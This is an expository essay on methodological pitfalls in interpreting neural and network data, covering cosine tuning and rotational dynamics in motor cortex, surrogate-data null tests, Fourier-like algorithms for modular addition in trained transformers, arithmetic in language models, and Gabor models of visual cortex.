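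Defenders of direction coding point out that the tuning is widespread and stable. Mahan and Georgopoulos (2013), in *Motor directional tuning across brain areas*, report that researchers have found it in almost every motor area they have examined, including the cerebellum, the thalamus and the globus pallidus. The tuning occurs in three dimensions as well as two and is present in the earliest changes in a cell's firing, and a cell's preferred direction stays the same when the monkey reaches further. Mahan and Georgopoulos explain the tuning by orderly connections between areas, together with local inhibition that limits how many cells become active.

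Critics can use the same list against them, because the areas on it have very different circuits. By Mahan and Georgopoulos's own account, the globus pallidus receives all of its inhibition from outside, while the cerebral cortex produces all of its own. If areas this different yield the same curve, the curve is weak evidence about any one circuit, and the linear argument explains the uniformity with fewer assumptions. That argument does not explain why cells with similar preferred directions cluster in cortex, though a map of muscles or of whole movements might.

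### Cells that a cosine fits without following it

So far the cells really have followed a cosine. But the fit can also look good when they do not. Consider a cell that fires at 20 cos θ spikes per second when that number is positive and is silent otherwise, so that it does nothing over half the circle. With eight targets, one of them at the peak, the best full cosine is 6.0 + 10 cos θ:

| Angle from the peak | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
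|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's rate | 20 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted cosine | 16.0 | 13.1 | 6.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |

The fit predicts 6 spikes per second at right angles to the peak, where the cell is silent, and impossible negative rates beyond that. It still explains 79% of the variance at the eight targets, and would explain 84% if the experimenter could test every direction. The score also depends on where the targets fall, and is 87% when the peak is midway between two of them.

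A cosine fits very sharp tuning curves poorly. A cell that fired for only one of the eight targets would have an R² of 0.29, and no one would call it a cosine cell. The problem is with moderately sharp curves, where the fit gives the right preferred direction and a respectable R² but the wrong shape.

Real cells tend to depart from the cosine in this way. Amirikian and Georgopoulos (2000) tested 20 directions instead of eight and found tuning that was typically sharper than a cosine. Tsytsarev and colleagues describe a general move towards the von Mises curve, which has an adjustable width. Up to a constant, this curve is exp(κ cos(θ − θp)), which is close to a cosine when κ is small. With κ = 2, the firing rate is halfway between its peak and trough about 49° from the peak, compared with 90° for a cosine.

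Sharper tuning rules out an exactly linear cell but leaves the critics' argument largely intact. Mazzetti and colleagues describe a model by Hatsopoulos and colleagues in which the probability of a spike is the exponential of a linear function of hand velocity, which gives a von Mises curve at any one moment. The half-silent cell above could likewise follow muscle length linearly but fire only above a threshold. In both cases, the shape of the tuning curve is evidence of how the cell converts its input into spikes, but not of whether that input concerns the hand or a muscle.

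Changing the arm's posture is a better test, because it separates quantities that normally vary together. If a cell encodes the direction of the hand, its preferred direction should stay the same when the monkey makes the same hand movement with the elbow raised. If the cell follows a muscle, its preferred direction should change, because gₓ and g_y depend on the joint angles. Scott and Kalaska ran this experiment and found that tuning in motor cortex did change with posture. However, Harrison and Murphy add that tuning is independent of posture in a greater proportion of cells in ventral premotor cortex, a neighbouring area. The result counts against the view that motor cortex in general encodes hand direction, but it does not show that direction tuning is always a by-product of cells following muscles.

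Preferred directions also change during a single reach. Mazzetti and colleagues reproduce recordings by Churchland and Shenoy of twelve cells whose preferred direction changed continuously. Averaging a cell's firing rate over the whole movement hides this change, so a cosine fitted to the average may not describe the cell's tuning at any moment. Partly for this reason, some researchers stopped asking what individual cells represent.

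### From tuning curves to rotations

Churchland and colleagues (2012) treated motor cortex as a *dynamical system*, in which the population's current activity largely determines its next activity. Preparing a movement sets the starting state, and the population's own dynamics then generate the activity that follows. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* explains why they looked for oscillations. If motor cortex contains oscillators of several frequencies, their outputs could add up to the required pattern of muscle activity, much as the terms of a Fourier series add up to a curve.

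They first used principal component analysis to reduce the activity of the population to six numbers at each moment, forming a state X. They then applied a method called jPCA, which fits the equation

dX/dt = MX

under the constraint that M is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions this leaves one adjustable number, ω:

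dx₁/dt = −ωx₂, dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The state always moves at right angles to its position, so it travels in a circle at a speed set by ω. The constraint rules out growth, decay and straight paths. Like a cosine fit, jPCA can only return the form it was designed to find, so the evidence has to come from how well that form fits.

The model fitted well. Reaching is not rhythmic, but the population state rotated briefly, at around 5 turns per second. It turned the same way across reaches, even those in opposite directions. Churchland and colleagues took this as evidence that motor cortex generates movement through internal dynamics and does not simply represent movement parameters.

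Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, asked which firing patterns produce these circles. If one neuron's rate is a sine of time and another's is a cosine, plotting the first against the second gives a circle, simply because one peaks before the other. They reanalysed a dataset published by Churchland's group, which contained the averaged responses of 218 neurons for 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by peak time, they found that the neurons peaked in sequence, in roughly the same order for every reach. They then averaged the activity of the early, middle and late thirds of the sorted neurons, and plotting the three averages against one another gave curved paths without jPCA.

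They then simulated 218 neurons under 108 conditions, with activity that hardly resembled that of motor cortex. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's, and the bump's height was random in each condition. The neurons had no direction tuning. jPCA returned circles for this population too, but not when all the neurons peaked at the same time.

By default, jPCA first subtracts each neuron's average over all conditions. The simulated conditions were so alike that the method initially returned noise, and circles appeared only when Lebedev and colleagues started the wave 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions. Without the subtraction, the circles appeared anyway. The altered simulation is plausible because animals do vary in when they start to move, though one could argue that the default method had correctly rejected the simplest kind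 of sequence.

### Null tests with surrogate data

A *null test* runs the same analysis on data or a system that lacks the claimed structure, to see whether the method finds it anyway. For recordings, the researcher usually makes *surrogate* datasets that keep some properties of the real data and scramble the rest. If only three of 1,000 surrogates show a rotation as strong as the one in the real data, the preserved properties alone are unlikely to explain it. The result depends on which properties the surrogates keep. If they keep too few, almost any real dataset will pass the test, and if they keep the claimed structure itself, no dataset can pass.

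*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) recounts how the tests of rotational dynamics became stricter. Churchland and colleagues shuffled their data between conditions to check for trivial rotations. Michaels and colleagues then simulated cells that merely represented movement parameters, found that jPCA gave rotations for them as well, and showed that the original shuffles could not distinguish these rotations from genuine rotational dynamics. They introduced a shuffle that preserved the correlations between neurons. Later researchers objected that all of these procedures damaged the data too much for a fair comparison.

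Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) used a more systematic method. They arranged the data as a three-way array of neurons, conditions and times, then generated surrogate datasets with the same means and the same covariances along each of the three dimensions, but otherwise as random as possible. The surrogates are as smooth in time as the recordings, and their neurons and conditions are similarly correlated. The rotations in motor cortex were stronger than those in the surrogates, which is the best evidence against the idea that smoothness and tuning alone produce them. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies the same test to recordings from people speaking, because a dataset with enough neurons and time points can contain almost any pattern by chance.

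The test does not refute the argument of Lebedev and colleagues, though. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* explains that the surrogates keep the covariances across neurons, conditions and time but not the interactions among these three. A firing sequence is such an interaction, since it ties particular neurons to particular times. A population that only fired in a consistent order should therefore also score higher than its surrogates.

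A negative result can also mislead. The same paper reports that neural populations with significant rotations lost significance when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle and movement signals. A non-significant result for the muscles was therefore not evidence that muscle activity lacks rotations, so the researchers instead compared the muscles with 1,000 equally small random samples of neurons.

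### Waves that come from smooth data

Shinn (2023) raised a more general problem, which he called phantom oscillations. Principal component analysis can produce waves from smooth data that contain no oscillation.

The reason resembles the argument about convolution and modular addition. Suppose the covariance between two moments depends only on how far apart they are. Multiplying a signal by the covariance table is then a convolution, apart from effects at the ends of the recording, and the Fourier basis diagonalises convolution. Principal components are the directions that the covariance table only rescales, so they are approximately waves. In smooth data, the slow waves carry the most variance and come first.

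Three time points are enough to see it. Give each point a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.5 with its immediate neighbours, and none with anything further away:

| Component | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 57% |
| Second | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 33% |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.50 | 10% |

These components are samples of a half wave, a full wave and one and a half waves, although the only structure in the input was a correlation between neighbours. Plotting one component against another gives smooth arcs and loops that are easy to mistake for a meaningful trajectory.

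Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one bump-shaped signal z(t), but which the experimenter records in separate sessions, so that neuron i has a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is approximately

yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where aᵢ is the size of its response and z′ is the slope of the bump. The population now seems to contain two signals, the bump and its slope. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so plotting one against the other gives a closed loop. An analyst could easily see a rotation in what is really one signal with imprecise timing.

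Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, connect this with the old finding that principal components of images look like Fourier waves. They conclude that any result from a method of this kind is consistent with many possible realities, and cite the work of Lebedev and colleagues as a case in which jPCA finds rotations that do not exist. This last claim is too strong, because the sequence in the simulation did make the population state rotate, but it lacked the internal dynamics that others had inferred from the rotation.

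Phantom oscillations by themselves do not overturn the result from motor cortex either. Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates are as smooth as the real data, so they should contain the same phantom waves, but the rotations in the real data were stronger. Smoothness is a much more serious problem for studies that judge rotation by eye or by R² alone, a practice that Kuzmina and colleagues say is common. It also matters outside neuroscience. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), for example, checks the principal components of a trained network against the patterns that Shinn described.

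### Internal dynamics, sequences or feedback

Supporters of the dynamical account have since tested it in ways that do not depend on finding a circle. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* uses the same three-way array of neurons, conditions and times. If cells reflect a few outside signals, each neuron is a mixture of those signals, and a few neurons suffice to reconstruct the others. If the activity follows linear dynamics, the starting state determines all later activity, so a few conditions suffice to reconstruct the rest. Every dataset from primary visual cortex was easier to reconstruct from a few neurons, and every dataset from motor cortex was easier to reconstruct from a few conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones reproduced the motor cortex result.

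This is stronger evidence than the rotations, because the method's results could have supported either account, and in visual cortex they supported the other one. It also distinguishes the recordings from the random simulation of Lebedev and colleagues, in which the height of each neuron's response varied independently across conditions, so responses in a few conditions could not represent those in the rest.

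Two further results support the same conclusion. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, found different dynamics in the two areas during the same reaches, so the analysis does not find the same dynamics in every set of active neurons. In *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, three monkeys reached for sequences of randomly placed targets. Movement direction corresponded to the path the population state took, and speed to how quickly the state travelled along that path. Direction thus remains important in the dynamical account, but as a property of the whole population's path.

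Kuzmina and colleagues give less weight to the differences between areas, because researchers have interpreted them so freely. Activity in the supplementary motor area did not rotate during reaching, and one explanation was that the area keeps track of context and time. When activity in part of the temporal lobe did rotate while people listened to speech, the explanation was that rotations can act as clocks. After comparing several datasets, Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon. They use "wave" to mean an order of firing that becomes visible when one sorts the neurons by peak time, whether or not the neurons are neighbours in the brain. Whether activity in different conditions rotates together depends mostly on how much it varies between conditions compared with within them.

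*Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) introduces rotational component analysis, which searches directly for the plane in which activity circulates most consistently in one direction. Principal component analysis can discard this plane if it carries little variance. In recordings from monkeys and people, the new method recovered rotations from individual trials better than jPCA did. Rotations in single trials cannot come from averaging trials with different timing, so this result removes some of the older doubts about averaging. However, searching for the most rotational plane makes finding one even more likely, and the paper shows that the method also finds rotations in data that have nothing to do with brains, so it needs null tests at least as much as jPCA does.

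The cause of the rotations is still in dispute. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* trained artificial networks to control a model arm using sensory feedback. Rotations appeared even in networks without recurrent connections, the internal loops that were supposed to generate them. Activity in monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, also rotated. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* describes a model with a spinal cord, sensory and motor cortex, and an arm with six muscles, in which direction tuning and oscillations emerge from feedback control. Cosine tuning and rotations therefore don't require motor cortex to represent direction or to contain its own oscillator.

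Researchers can alter such models in ways that are difficult in a living brain. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) compares rotations with surrogate data and perturbs the structure of a recurrent network to measure how much individual units contribute to the rotations. The comparison can show only that a rotation is stronger than simpler features of the data would produce, but perturbing the network can test whether a movement depends on it.

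## The view that several descriptions can be right: how networks add numbers

Rival accounts of the rotations in motor cortex disagree about what causes the rotations, so an experiment could show that one account is wrong. Two accounts can also differ because they describe a system at different levels of detail, and then both may be right. The processor that Jonas and Kording studied, for example, consists of transistors, which form logic gates, which carry out the instructions of a game. A technician looking for a faulty part and a programmer changing the game need different descriptions of the processor, but the two are compatible.

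Some researchers think that accounts of brains and artificial networks are often related in this way. On this view, each tool reveals part of a system's real structure, and which account to use depends on what one wants to predict or change. Addition is a good test of this view because researchers have studied it with many tools, sometimes in the same trained networks.

### Clocks and pizzas

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed places numbers on circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the *clock* and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention, which weights each position according to the input, and one with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings in fixed proportions. Both placed the numbers on circles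 at several frequencies.

With w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, the clock gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

To compute this, a network has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Ordinary attention can multiply, but constant attention cannot. Zhong and colleagues proposed that the second network instead uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

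The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. On an ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers, these four pairs all add up to 4:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 7 and 9 | 8 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on the line between 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock, and no other answer shares that line. The area closest to each line forms two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the procedure the *pizza*. It fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum.

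The network still has to get from half the angle to the whole angle. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, it can do so with absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative values with zero. The pizza's score is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

Both networks added perfectly, so their answers did not reveal which procedure they used. Zhong and colleagues took the network with constant attention, reduced its embeddings to one circle at a time, and compared its logits with the two formulas. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. An analyst who had tried only the clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%. With one circle, the network was right on only 33% of pairs,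 and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91%, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

They also devised two measures that distinguish the procedures automatically. *Gradient symmetry* is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It should be perfect for a pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answers' logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread across all pairs. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary. When Zhong and colleagues varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary, networks switched from pizzas to clocks, and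 wider networks switched later.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or looping Lissajous-like curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces Lissajous curves, so some of the excluded networks may use the same waves in a mixture that principal component analysis failed to separate.

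### One algorithm for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 4, 9 or 14. Only 14 is in both lists, so the number is 14. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

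The theorem applies only when the modulus has suitable factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset* as a set of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for one frequency. In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the wave of frequency 1 was positive for the candidates 0, 1 and 2, and the wave of frequency 2 was positive for 1, 4 and 5. Each of these sets is an approximate coset, and only the right answer, 1, is in both. This description applies whether the network multiplies the embeddings or averages them.

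To test it, they trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Before the step that removes negative values, nearly all first-layer units closely followed a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

Here n is the modulus, f is the unit's frequency, and φ and ψ are the starting phases of the two waves. Replacing the units with fitted curves left accuracy at 100% across many training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

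McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs few frequencies. If its logits are a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. In networks trained on very different moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This helps answer a question that the proof by Edelman and colleagues left open, because it shows that a handful of frequencies already gives a reasonable margin. But it does not explain why training stops at a handful. One-layer networks that receive one-hot lists directly learn every frequency, while those with a trained embedding or a second layer learn far fewer, and McCracken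 and colleagues say they do not know why.

### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers later rejected the distinction between clocks and pizzas altogether. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined all the units of one frequency together. Write θₐ for 2πfa/n and θ_b for 2πfb/n. If each unit has the same phase φ for both inputs, its activity before negative values are removed is

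cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The phase varies from unit to unit, but the two expressions in brackets do not, so two numbers determine the activity of the whole group. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc when plotted for every pair of inputs. If the two phases are unrelated, the group's activity depends on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle. These trace out a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle for each input.

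Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then analysed the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. In the groups of units they examined, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in both the clock network and the pizza network, and both formed a disc. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus instead, with four components each explaining about 25% of the variance.

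Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used topology, which classifies shapes by their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. In 100 training runs for each design and depth, transformers with either kind of attention mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles after that. The method sometimes misses small holes. When the researchers checked apparent discs in the logits by hand, all were rings.

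They conclude that clocks are possible in theory but do not occur naturally. Their theorem cannot support this, because it assumes that every unit is a wave in a plus a wave in b. That form contains no products, so the assumption rules out the clock. The discs are better evidence, but other results count against the conclusion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two measures from the clock and pizza study and found that the distance between the distributions for the two kinds of transformer was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetry. They describe the two kinds as very close on every measure, but 0.78 is not much less than the 0.97 that separates ordinary transformers from networks that just add the embeddings. They also found first-layer units in ordinary transformers that carried an additional wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. Ordinary attention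 thus seems to do some of what the clock requires, in a layer that otherwise resembles a pizza.

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) address a different question, why training produces circles at all. They argue that the output weights organise first. Once these weights lie in a plane, the error signal that reaches earlier layers also lies in that plane, and weight decay shrinks everything outside it. Within the plane, even spacing around a circle gives the lowest loss. A standard theory of classifiers predicts that 97 possible answers will spread over 96 dimensions, but the circle needs only two. They calculate that using all 96 would improve the loss by no more than a constant, while the benefit of using two grows with the number of answers.

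This theory is compatible with both procedures, since each starts from numbers on a circle. It fits less well with evidence about the number of circles. Tan and colleagues start from a network that has settled on one plane, and thus one frequency, but McCracken and colleagues report that such networks are rare because their margins are poor.

### A helix in language models

Language models mostly add numbers without a modulus, so the earlier argument for waves only partly applies to them. But the last digit of a sum wraps round, because it follows addition modulo 10. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports on three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which the researchers analysed most closely, answered 80.5% of these sums correctly.

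A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activity for the numbers up to 360 showed prominent waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The activity also had a roughly linear component, so they modelled the activity for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where C is a matrix of fitted weights and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. One circle plus a line makes a helix, and they call the whole structure a generalised helix. Some of the choices came from the analysts. They included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens, and the wave of period 2 disappeared from the spectrum when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360.

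They therefore tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J with the wrong first number, patched in either the activity for the right number or an approximation to it, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. Their comparisons included the first nine principal components, the same circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial. The table gives each approximation's best result across layers, as a percentage of the best result with the actual activity:

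| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| Subtracting 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Dividing by 5 and rounding down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |

For addition, the helix preserves most of the information that the model uses, and the circles account for nearly all of its advantage over the polynomial. In a null test, a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the form is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. However, the helix did worse than principal components on division and multiplication, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers has further structure.

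The comparisons also leave out an obvious alternative, a code with a separate entry for each last digit. Any function of the last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, so finding waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 is not enough to show that the digits lie on circles. The lack of prominent waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2½ is some evidence against the simplest such code, in which all the digits are equally distinct from one another.

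Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but the line alone would not be enough for addition. When they used it to add, it was right less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses a version of the clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position in the text. Blocks of ordinary units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum worked better than 27 principal components. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and that step distinguishes a clock from a pizza. Their evidence is therefore stronger for circular representations of a, b and a + b than for the clock itself.

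### Heuristics and parallel paths

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They used activation patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96% of the performance of Llama 3 8B, their main model. In the middle and late layers, about 200 units per layer were enough to keep performance high.

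Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these units' activity against the two input numbers and found recognisable patterns. One unit was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. They defined the types of pattern by eye, then used an algorithm to assign a unit to a type if the inputs that activated it overlapped enough with those the pattern predicted. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. They call the result a "bag of heuristics", in which many simple rules each make the right answer slightly more likely.

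Removing all the units of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. Removing units that matched a particular problem did more damage than removing the same number of unrelated units. The account explained mistakes less well. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching units, on average, than problems it got right, and those units contributed only slightly less in total to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types themselves and that the model's own categories may differ.

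Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used another tool, the attribution graph, to study Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* explains that this method first replaces the model's blocks of ordinary units with more interpretable components trained to approximate them. The graph then shows which parts of this replacement model influence which others on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, one path combined rough sizes and got about 92, while a parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

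The graph is easy to follow, but it describes the replacement model directly and the original model only where the two compute in the same way. Each graph also covers only one sum, so finding out whether a path is general requires comparing many graphs.

### Which accounts can be true together

These descriptions of language models overlap considerably. The helix's waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 together encode the last digit, and its line and its wave of period 100 encode rough size. A unit that reads the wave of period 10 and is active only near its peak will respond to a few neighbouring last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would class as a heuristic. A network that adds up many such units could still be using an algorithm, since the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed also adds up hundreds of units, each responding to a simple pattern.

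Each account is also useful for something different. The helix helps to explain why over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, since numbers 10 apart lie at the same point on three of its four circles. The heuristics can be used to identify which units to remove to disrupt a given sum. The pizza formula predicts which pairs of numbers a damaged network will add incorrectly. The approximate Chinese remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus.

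But some of the claims conflict:

| Claims | Can both be true? |
|---|---|
| A unit follows a wave of period 10, and it is a heuristic for the last digit | Yes, if it is active only near the wave's peak |
| Clocks and pizzas take different steps, and both narrow down the answer with approximate cosets | Yes, because the cosets leave the steps open |
| GPT-J uses a helix, and Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough size with a last digit | Yes, and a helix could supply both kinds of information |
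| Ordinary attention multiplies the embeddings, and clocks do not occur in trained networks | Not if the multiplication produces the answer, though a network could do a little of it |
| Networks settle on one circle, and they use several frequencies | Not of the same network |
| Late units read a shared representation of the sum, and each responds independently to the input numbers | Not of the same unit |

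The last conflict is where Kantamneni and Tegmark really disagree with Nikankin and colleagues. An experiment could test it by replacing the helix for the sum with the helix for a different sum, while leaving the information about a and b in place. The answer should change to match the new helix if late units use the sum's helix, and mostly stay the same if they respond independently to a and b. The success of the nine-parameter helix favours a shared representation in GPT-J. The same fit was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied in most depth, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

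### Does compatibility protect accounts from refutation?

Critics can object that defenders can save almost any account by moving to a more abstract level whenever a result contradicts it. The approximate Chinese remainder account shows that this worry is reasonable. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency of the right kind, along with others that matched no exact coset, so the researchers widened the hypothesis.

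The wider claim is much harder to refute. They acknowledge that any unit that follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and their definition allows a set to include every number. So once an analyst has shown that the units follow waves, finding approximate cosets adds no evidence. Experiments could more easily have refuted other parts of the account. The number of frequencies could have grown in proportion to the modulus, as it does in one-layer networks without a trained embedding, and replacing the units with fitted waves could have ruined the networks' accuracy.

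Defenders of compatible accounts can answer the objection by showing how to translate one account into the other and checking that both predict the same result for the same intervention. For instance, if last-digit heuristics take their input from the helix, then removing its waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 should disable those heuristics and largely spare the ones that respond to a range of sizes, a prediction that could turn out to be false. Saying that two networks share an algorithm without specifying its steps is much harder to prove false but much less informative, because at the most abstract level every network that adds correctly computes the sum.

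## How much does the familiar form leave out? Gabor functions in visual cortex

Researchers can test an account of modular addition on every pair of numbers, but they can't show an animal every image. Olshausen points out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* that even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A description of visual neurons may therefore be accurate for the cells and images that researchers chose and still miss most of what the area does. Critics say the Gabor function misses most of what primary visual cortex (V1) does in this way. Defenders reply that it captures the most important properties of many cells, and that nothing as simple has replaced it.

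### Simple cells and the Gabor function

Hubel and Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They mapped each cell's *receptive field*, the part of the visual field where light affects the cell's firing. They called a cell *simple* if its receptive field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, effects added up within each region, the two kinds of region opposed each other, and the map of the regions predicted how the cell would respond to other spots and bars (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*). They called cells that did not meet this definition *complex*. A typical complex cell prefers bars of one orientation but responds to light and dark bars alike, throughout its receptive field.

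A Gabor function describes the map of a simple cell by a formula:

g(x, y) = exp[−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²] · cos(2πfx′ + φ)

Here x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ is the position across the stripes and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the position along them, so θ sets the orientation. The cosine produces the stripes, with f cycles per degree of visual angle and a phase φ. The exponential makes them fade over a distance set by σ, and γ sets how elongated the patch is. With φ = 0, a bright stripe lies in the middle with a darker one on either side, while with φ = 90°, a bright and a dark stripe lie side by side. To predict a response, one multiplies the image's brightness at each point by g and adds up the results.

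Dennis Gabor proposed the one-dimensional version in 1946 for signals such as sound. A filter that covers a small area necessarily responds to a wide range of frequencies, and a filter for a narrow range must cover a larger area. If Δx is the standard deviation of the filter's squared profile and Δf that of its squared spectrum, then

Δx · Δf ≥ 1/4π ≈ 0.08

A Gabor with σ = 0.2° has Δx = 0.14° and Δf = 0.56 cycles per degree, which multiply to this minimum. Doubling σ doubles Δx and halves Δf. In 1985 Daugman extended the argument to two dimensions, where a filter also has to be longer to measure orientation more precisely, and argued that simple cells are close to the best compromise. Strictly, only a cosine and a sine Gabor taken together reach the minimum, so the argument applies better to pairs of cells than to single cells.

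Measurements of size and bandwidth led researchers to different formulas. Kulikowski, Marčelja and Bishop, in *Theory of spatial position and spatial frequency relations in the receptive fields*, concluded that Gabor's functions describe simple cells well along the preferred direction of motion. *The uncertainty principal in vision* reports that size times bandwidth is 1.2 in cat cortex, and infers that the profiles are waves that stop abruptly at the edge of the field. The number fits, because such a wave of length D has a spectrum about 1.2/D wide at half its height. For a Gabor, with both widths measured at half height, the product would be about 0.9, so a modest difference in one measured number can decide between the two formulas.

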